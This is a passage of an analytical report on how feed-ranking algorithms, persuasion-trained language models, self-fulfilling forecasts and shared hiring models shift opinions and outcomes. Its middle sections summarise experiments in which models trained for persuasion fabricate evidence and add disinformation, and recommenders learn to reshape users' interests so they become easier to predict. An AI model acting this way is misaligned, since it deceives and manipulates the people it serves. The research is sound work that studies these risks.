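The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Most people's estimates are near the centre, so most highlights then go to items close to the truth, and a higher η improves what people read. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of national news and politics, but not of sport or entertainment. The same ranking rule could therefore help people find a good restaurant but mislead them about an election. The model also assumes that opinion centres on the truth, so more extreme views are always less accurate.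 On a question where most people are wrong, those far from the centre may be right.

Germano and colleagues used Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018 as a test outside the model. The update gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. They compared how two groups' answers to opinion surveys changed after it. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely than others to place themselves outside the moderate categories, from a starting level of 36%. The change became detectable in the third month. Their hostility toward other parties' supporters (affective polarisation) rose by about 0.12 standard deviations on the published estimates. The article's text gives 0.9, but its own figures don't support that. In the United States, Facebook users became about 7 points more likely than users of other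 social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a starting level of 19%.

Unlike the experiments below, these comparisons cover whole populations, but Facebook did not assign the update at random. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook use. Italy also held an election in March 2018. Leaving out the campaign months makes the estimates larger, but internet users could still have reacted differently than non-users to the election result.

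### What feeds show and what users say they want

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's actual ranking algorithm in February 2023, using 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because both sets were collected for the same person on the same day, the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of whom to follow, at least in the short run.

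The ranker chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. If tweets follow a bell curve, this moves a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. Readers said the ranker's tweets left them feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

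For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. Over all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranker's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a reasonable proxy for what participants wanted on most material but a poor one on politics, which fits the distinction in Germano's model between political news and entertainment.

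Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by these stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, and readers felt happier. But these changes came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about the same. People who say they dislike hostility seem mostly to dislike hostility toward their own side. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without showing readers more of their own side.

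The re-ranking drew on only twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include. Compared with Twitter users overall, the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, although people normally scroll past many. The study doesn't show whether the feelings lasted beyond the survey.

Twitter wouldn't let outsiders set the weights, so it was hard to know what its ranker was doing. William Brady and colleagues instead ran an experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose open design meant they could build the rankers themselves. *Nature* published the results in May 2026. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential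 election and randomly gave each one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", demoted people who posted constantly and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Almost a quarter of Bluesky posts already contained political language and about 6% were toxic, according to MediaCat's *Study: Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths*. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

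Users of the third feed saw less toxic material than users of the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more. This suggests that people can have a feed they like without putting up with outrage. It doesn't show that a commercial platform would earn as much from such a feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the effects may differ in size on other networks.

In August 2026, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported another mismatch, between people's values and the posts that X (formerly Twitter) shows them. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, they asked 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the person has chosen, and "For You" feed, which the ranker fills. Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more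 likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the ranker counts their objections as interest.

An earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let participants set up a feed around their own values and found that its order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feed. But if a post conflicts with someone's values, that is weak evidence that they would rather not have seen it. For example, a person who values tolerance may badly want to know about an intolerant law. Epstein also warns that feeds built on users' values could echo their tastes.

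What people say about a feed while scrolling may be a poor guide to what they would want on reflection. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports a test of several rankers. Engagement ranking led participants to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any of the alternatives, yet they rated its feeds as more "insightful". Accuracy is a better standard where a question has a known answer, but many political questions don't have one.

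### Switching the algorithm on and off

Rankers change what people see, but altering them apparently didn't change what people thought in experiments around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and a third demoted sources that shared the user's politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) summarises all three as having null effects on polarisation and other political attitudes. The chronological feed did change the political content that people saw, and they used the platforms less, so the treatment was strong enough to notice.

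Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning the ranked feed on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. Within each of these groups, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep the one they had. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points.

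| Outcome | Switching the ranker on | Switching the ranker off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Puts Republican issues first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Differences as large as those in the first column would seldom arise by chance alone, and those in the second column are indistinguishable from zero. When people switched the ranker on, an index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure of this. Neither switching the ranker on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with or how they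 felt about the other side.

The ranker also changed what was in the feed. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 15% to 17%, and liberal posts only from 32% to 33%.

Gauthier and colleagues think their results are consistent with Meta's because the ranker changes whom people follow. It shows users posts by activists they have never heard of, and they follow some of them, so those activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed too. After seven weeks with the ranker on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched it on. Someone who had used the ranker for years would already have found such accounts, so turning it off would change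 less. Everyone in Meta's chronological-feed experiment started with a ranked feed, so the experiment could test only the effect of turning the ranker off.

The same reasoning explains why leaving a platform can affect people's views, since it cuts them off from the accounts there as well as the ranking system. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised.

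The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. No participant had the ranker switched on and then off again. The claim that opinions did not move back relies on comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had stayed on the default one. The first group was slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The result held after the sample was reweighted to balance these traits, but a preference for controlling one's own feed could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one. A cleaner test would assign new users to each feed at random and later switch some of them to the other feed.

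The accounts people follow also can't fully explain why opinions didn't change when users turned the ranker off, because their feeds did change. Posts from news outlets increased and posts from liberal activists decreased. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the posts people find most persuasive stayed in the feed. Opinions may also take longer than seven weeks to fade, or posts from news outlets may not persuade people much.

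Ranking can also influence long-standing users. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Piccardi and colleagues reduced affective polarisation among existing X users within ten days by demoting posts likely to polarise them. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* puts the number of users at 1,256. Removing a ranker is different from removing hostile posts, because a chronological feed still shows whatever the user's chosen accounts post. A platform that wanted to undo the effects of its ranking might therefore do better to change the ranking than to abolish it.

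### Whether X's owner is in charge

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after Gauthier's experiment. He is an obvious candidate for the person in control because he had the power to change the ranking, but it is harder to tell whether he intended the shift in 2023.

An experiment by Twitter staff and outside academics, with about two million users, found that the ranker already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources before Elon Musk bought the company. The preference therefore didn't start with him, although he could have kept or strengthened it.

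Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the feeds that Milli's team had collected to see which accounts gained from the ranking. Right-leaning accounts gained, whatever the user's own politics. But the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. They conclude that the ranker probably promoted these accounts because of their behaviour and Musk's attention, rather than their politics as such.

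That finding doesn't rule out that Musk influenced the outcome. If he helped right-leaning accounts by replying to them, controlling for his attention would hide his influence. His own account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. But participants also followed his account more than any other, so a ranker that rewards popularity might have produced this difference without anyone instructing it to favor him. The analysis finds correlations in two weeks of data and can't distinguish these explanations.

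X is therefore poor evidence for a shift that nobody intends. Musk may have wanted the conservative shift, in which case he was using media ownership as other owners have long done. Even if he didn't want it, he could have ordered different weights, and users had a company to complain to. The Bluesky experiment is better evidence because its engagement feed spread outrage even though the researchers who built it had no wish to do so. However, it supports a narrower claim, because it found that the feed changed what people saw and how they perceived others but found no change in how they behaved.

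### From individual opinions to collective outcomes

A shift of a few points among the users of one platform may make little difference to a country. Suppose one voter in ten started using a feed like X's, and the share of them who thought the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, as in Gauthier's experiment. The national share would rise by about half a point. That could matter in a very close vote, but not in most others. Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure votes, and they found no shift in party identification, which changes slowly.

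The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. X's ranker raised the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% to 9.3%, and of those shown to Republicans and independents from 52.4% to 54.2%. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out when people vote. In Germano's model, by contrast, both extremes gain equally, so average opinion need not move. The damage would come from people growing further apart, which could make agreement harder without changing who wins.

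An experiment on individuals may also overestimate or underestimate the collective effect, because people talk to one another. A changed opinion could spread to friends who never saw the feed, or friends could talk the person out of it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for every user at once. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but it rose in about a third of the months. Users' attention also spread more evenly over the accounts they already followed. The simulation let people see only accounts they had retweeted before, so it left out new discoveries, which are central to Gauthier's explanation. It still shows that a change to everyone's feed can have different effects at different times.

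Germano and colleagues suggest that their Facebook results differ from Meta's because the 2018 update reached everyone and had months to take effect, whereas the 2020 experiments changed the feeds of a small number of volunteers for three months at most. The explanation is reasonable, but the studies with the strongest designs still found no effect on polarisation, while one with a weaker design did. Because the randomised experiments left most people's feeds unchanged, they also gave parties and publishers no reason to post anything different.

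## How suppliers of information and the data itself adapt to the intermediary

A shift that would otherwise fade could last if suppliers of information adapt to the intermediary, or if developers retrain it on data it helped produce.

### What parties and publishers did after Facebook's 2018 update

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018 would strengthen ties between friends and relatives. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, from internal documents, that the company also worried that users were commenting and posting less. Facebook's internal scoring gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare.

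That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching users. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, those comments carried the same weight as 480,000 likes. Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

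Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the update. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but did what worked. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If so, the ranking affected the policies voters could choose between as well as how politicians talked.

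These reports come from people with a stake in the matter, and nobody checked them against the posts. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a motive to complain. The Polish estimate is harder to dismiss, because a party gains little by admitting that its posts had become more negative, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

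Data on what pages posted leave the cause less clear. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tracks pages after an earlier ranking change, in June 2016, which favoured friends and family. The political share of their posts didn't change detectably for two years and then rose, by up to 9.1% after four. The study links this rise to the 2016 change. But the rise began in mid-2018, a few months after the newer update, and the period also includes a presidential campaign, so the timing can't distinguish between these possible causes. Research described in Salon's *Facebook algorithm may favor GOP over Democrats* (2022) found that local Republican parties in the United States began to receive far more attention than local Democratic ones during 2018. Meta disputes that the update was responsible.

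Adaptation can also improve what suppliers produce. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to show users more high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examines how German newspapers responded. Each newspaper's posts became more politically varied, and the concentration of viewpoints within a newspaper fell by about half a standard deviation. Because suppliers adapt to what the platform rewards, the choice of what to reward determines whether their adaptation helps readers.

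Facebook's leaders probably did not intend at first to make Polish politics angrier, but the company's own researchers described the harm in an internal report in 2019. By 2020 the leaders could have partly removed its cause. In April of that year an employee, Anna Stepanov, proposed ending a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook had already ended the boost for civic and health information, and tests suggested that this reduced false content. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if it would reduce engagement much.

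### Language models that learn to please an audience

A language model can learn from a few thousand examples what a platform rewards, which takes a party's staff months to work out. El and Zou tested what else models learn in the process. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

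For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that had produced it. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model then competed against the original, untrained model on 1,024 new items per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged how many messages contained misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content.

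The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate above 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Kind of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
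| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common for both models. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. After training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail the product description didn't mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

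The experiment's best-known numbers are less reliable than they look. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The 14% figure is also unreliable. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training. The whole increase comes from the third run and averages about three extra pitches in 1,024. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much better supported, because the count went from about 17 posts to 49 and barely varied between runs.

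El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But on average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. What a model learns therefore depends on the audience it is trained to persuade. The results may also depend on the judge, GPT-4o. Human checkers agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled messages, but when only 2% of messages are deceptive, even a few false alarms could make up much of the total.

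The persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This doesn't show that they preferred the false descriptions. Real customers can also return a product or leave a bad review, which the simulated customers could not. El and Zou accept that feedback from real users might penalise invented claims.

In El and Zou's experiment, each model learned from its own drafts and no two sellers kept adapting to each other, so the race to the bottom they describe did not take place. In such a race, two rivals that trained equally well could each end up winning half the time again, with both keeping any deceptive habits they had learned, like the two news outlets that both turned sensational. Outside rules can limit this. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou train one of its models on election material, though they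 found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### Later experiments

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) gives stronger evidence that rewarding persuasion encourages fabrication. Language models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, and any claim not on the list counted as a fabrication. This is a clearer standard than asking a judge whether a sales pitch seems misleading.

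The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief changed over three rounds. With a juror who began at a 10% chance of conviction, 100 steps of training raised the smaller model's average effect on that belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrications also increased when the same models, without further training, tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice.

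False and coercive arguments were among those most closely associated with success, but so was logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. Training also made the models worse at recognising fabrications, so some of their false claims were probably errors rather than deliberate deceit. When Wei and colleagues taught the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used about as many false or coercive tactics per trial. Penalties cut the use of forbidden tactics by more than half, but the models then gained much less persuasive power. If only one company adopted such penalties, it could lose customers to its competitors. The same model served as the juror and as the auditor that counted fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the measurement.

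Other experiments have had mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by simulated bargaining agents, including fine-tuned ones. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in how often a model lied after 50 steps of training that rewarded business results. The run was short, so it may have missed a slower effect. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against one another for work lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but they did not win more often. Competition should produce deception only where deception gives an advantage, and that varies with how easily the audience can check.

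### When the first reader is a machine

Besides writing for people, publishers increasingly write for AI search tools, which read pages and compose an answer. El and Zou discuss a similar situation in shopping, where a customer's AI assistant might read product descriptions and decide what to buy. The seller would then try to persuade the assistant. They point out that using a language model to simulate the audience would no longer be a weakness of their method, because the real audience would also be a language model.

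A publisher that wants to appear in AI answers can likewise submit several drafts of an article to a model and keep the one it quotes. This is El and Zou's training procedure with a search tool in place of the customers. The selection could favour clearly sourced drafts if the tool tends to quote them. It could also favour superficial features, since language models may prefer text that resembles their own. El and Zou raise this possibility about their simulated audience. Human readers who saw only the answer wouldn't correct this.

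Simulations can't show how far publishers have adapted in this way. A better study would compare articles on the same subject from publishers that depend heavily on AI search and publishers that don't, before and after the tools became popular. It would also have to check the articles' accuracy, because a change in style alone wouldn't necessarily leave readers worse informed.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

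Feedback can occur even if no supplier tries to please the intermediary. Suppose a bank uses software to forecast what percentage of a group of borrowers will default. At the ordinary interest rate, 10% would. The bank charges more when the forecast is higher, and the extra cost pushes some borrowers into default. Each point of forecast risk adds half a point of actual defaults:

outcome = 10 + forecast/2

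The developers first train the bank's software on borrowers who paid the ordinary interest rate, so it forecasts that 10% will default. The bank raises the interest rate accordingly, and 15% default. The developers retrain the software on this figure, it forecasts 15%, and the bank raises the interest rate again. Now 17.5% of borrowers default. As the cycle repeats, the default rate rises to 18.75% and eventually settles at 20%. The forecast is then exactly right, because 10 + 20/2 = 20, but it has also doubled the number of defaults.

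*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. It defines a model as "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged. The bank's 20% forecast is stable in this sense.

Retraining doesn't always reach such a point. In the example, it works because each round halves the distance to 20. If each point of forecast risk added 1.2 points of defaults, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4 and onwards until everybody defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when

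ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce. γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so convergence is guaranteed when ε is below γ/β. If the bank penalises squared errors, γ and β are both 2, which makes that limit 1. Since ε is one half, the forecasts converge. Convergence is not guaranteed if the loss has no positive minimum curvature, however weakly the data respond.

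Sudden responses can prevent convergence too. For example, a navigation app might divert drivers from a bridge whenever it forecasts a traffic jam. The drivers stay away, so the bridge is clear. The retrained app then forecasts a clear bridge, and everyone takes the bridge and causes a jam. The forecasts alternate as long as the developers keep retraining the app in this way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden responses are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction passes a threshold.

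Perdomo and colleagues also show their theory covers people who adapt on purpose, such as loan applicants who open or close credit lines to improve their scores. The Polish party's posts fit this pattern in principle, but nobody has measured how strongly parties respond to a change in ranking, so no one can yet check whether the condition for convergence holds there.

Convergence is reassuring only about the accuracy of the forecasts. The bank's records would show perfect forecasts but not that the forecasts were causing half of the defaults. To find that out, the bank would have to charge some borrowers the ordinary rate whatever their score, and compare them with the rest. If it stopped charging more for higher forecast risk, however, new borrowers would default at 10% again. The effect is this easy to reverse partly because of how Perdomo and colleagues set up the theory, in which the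 data depend only on the current model and not on earlier ones. Removing a model doesn't so easily undo a borrower's bankruptcy or a reader's change of mind. The theory can explain why a shift persists while the system runs, but it can't show that the shift would remain after people switched the system off.

### Scoring better by changing the users

A stable model can have larger errors than another model would. Suppose one group has a 70% chance of some outcome and another has a 30% chance, and that a forecast moves a group's real chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which match the true chances they produce. Forecasts of 83% and 17% would overshoot, since the true chances would then be about 77% and 23%, but their average squared error would be smaller. This is because the exaggerated forecasts push people toward more certain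 behaviour, which is easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining misses this opportunity because each round treats the data as given. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when a learning system would find it. If developers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by understanding its users better. It can also improve by making users' interests more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" when the learner doesn't act on it.

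Krueger and colleagues first built a simple test. A program had to predict two random numbers centred on zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. An ordinary learning algorithm did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner, repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. In large populations, the learners often did learn to exploit it. Nobody had changed the goal, but the selection step favoured copies that had made their own later predictions easier.

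In another test, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. It was supposed to maximize only its immediate reward, which meant defecting every time. Population-based training again produced programs that gave up immediate reward for later reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, did the same in three of five runs, without any selection between copies. Designing a system to be short-sighted is evidently not enough to remove an incentive.

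The last experiment simulated a news recommender. By design, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more likely to return if the top article suited them. With population-based training, the recommender improved its accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the audience typically ended up with only one type of user. The additional shift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

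Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation would benefit another. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. The researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, so the experiment can't show that real recommenders change people this way, but it does show that the training method matters as well as the goal. A company that tests several versions of a recommender for months and keeps the one with the best results is also selecting between learners, and could favour a version that had changed its users without anyone noticing.

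Research on language models provides related but different evidence. Wei and colleagues cite Williams and others (2025), who found that models became more deceptive when trained on human feedback. In Wei and colleagues' own Old Bailey experiment, changing the juror's belief was the stated goal, so the incentive was never hidden. Neither result shows a system changing what people want to make them easier to satisfy.

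Such a finding would also be hard to interpret, because people's preferences change anyway. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI system has no untouched set of preferences to serve. They would judge a system by whether people's values develop in ways those people endorse on reflection. But a system that has shaped someone's values for years may have shaped that reflection too, so asking long-standing users whether they are content is a weak test. A better test would randomly assign new users to different recommenders and later ask each group what it thinks of the preferences the other groups have acquired.

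## What happens when many decision-makers rely on similar models

A crowd can judge well even if most of its members judge badly, as long as they make different mistakes. When a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so the average tends to be close to the true weight. If they had all looked at the same faulty scale first, their errors would be similar and averaging wouldn't remove them.

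In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region that grows a single crop. The danger is correlated errors: when one decision-maker gets a case wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too. Critics worry about this in hiring and lending, and shared pricing software and uniform risk scores in hospitals and courts raise similar questions. When a group relies on many information intermediaries, their small errors tend to cancel out if they are independent and add up if they are correlated.

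### How much a correlated crowd is worth

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. Any two people's errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if the two always rise and fall together. The average of all *n* estimates then has an error variance of

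σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent people would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This *m* is the effective number of independent sources. A hundred judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent judges. At a correlation of 0.77, they are equivalent to about 1.3. Adding more judges barely helps because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.2 even a million judges are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

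The formula assumes equally good judges, the same correlation between every pair, and a plain average. Giving extra weight to the few judges with unusual information could do better than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares on every question. If all hundred people always guess 20 kilograms too high, that doesn't affect the correlation, because correlation measures how errors vary around their own average. Adding judges won't remove that bias.

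In hiring, the average error rate often matters less than the chance that every employer wrongly rejects the same applicant. Suppose five employers each wrongly turn down a qualified applicant 30% of the time. All five will turn the applicant down about once in 400 cases if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they use the same model.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied this repeated rejection of the same people in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They proposed that systems built from shared parts are more likely to produce the same outcomes for the same individuals. Kim, Garg and colleagues took up this hypothesis in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan describe the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that the firms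 all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

### Why firms might share a model that leaves them worse off

Employers can also lose from monoculture, even when the shared model is better than their own judgement. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), using a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A randomly chosen firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then hires the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

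Suppose two firms are choosing among three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Neither firm can see these values. Each can rely on its own staff, who rank the candidates imperfectly and independently of the other firm's staff, or on an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. In both cases, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%.

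The table shows the average value of each firm's hire, with firm A's figure first.

| | B uses its staff | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its staff** | 6.21, 6.21 | 6.14, 6.38 |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 6.38, 6.14 | 6.18, 6.18 |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.18, although they would have got 6.21 if both had relied on their staff. The two news outlets ended up worse off for the same reason.

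The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 7.36 on average instead of 7.14, because the algorithm is more accurate, but the second is worth 5.00 instead of 5.27. The second firm takes the next name on a list the first firm has already used, whereas its own staff would have given a fresh opinion of the remaining two candidates.

The loss is less than half a percent, and the trap exists only for a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. At 58%, a firm whose rival already used it would do better to keep its own staff. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, as restated in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), is that under this model of ranking errors, such a trap exists for some better algorithm however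 accurate the staff are. The theorem doesn't show that real hiring software falls within that range.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found a much larger effect in a 2024 model with many firms. As the number of firms with independent rankings grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%. Adding firms doesn't bring this improvement when they all share one imperfect ranking. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that the result depends on large errors being rare. If they are common enough, some firm will greatly overrate almost any candidate, and jobs under independent rankings are distributed by chance.

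### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues looked for correlated errors in two public leaderboards that test many language models on the same multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking a wrong answer at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

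Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. Yet a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to detect by comparing the models' answers.

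Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because a good test includes tempting wrong answers, so a class of students would also agree on their mistakes more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, but they didn't give people the same questions. They do cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

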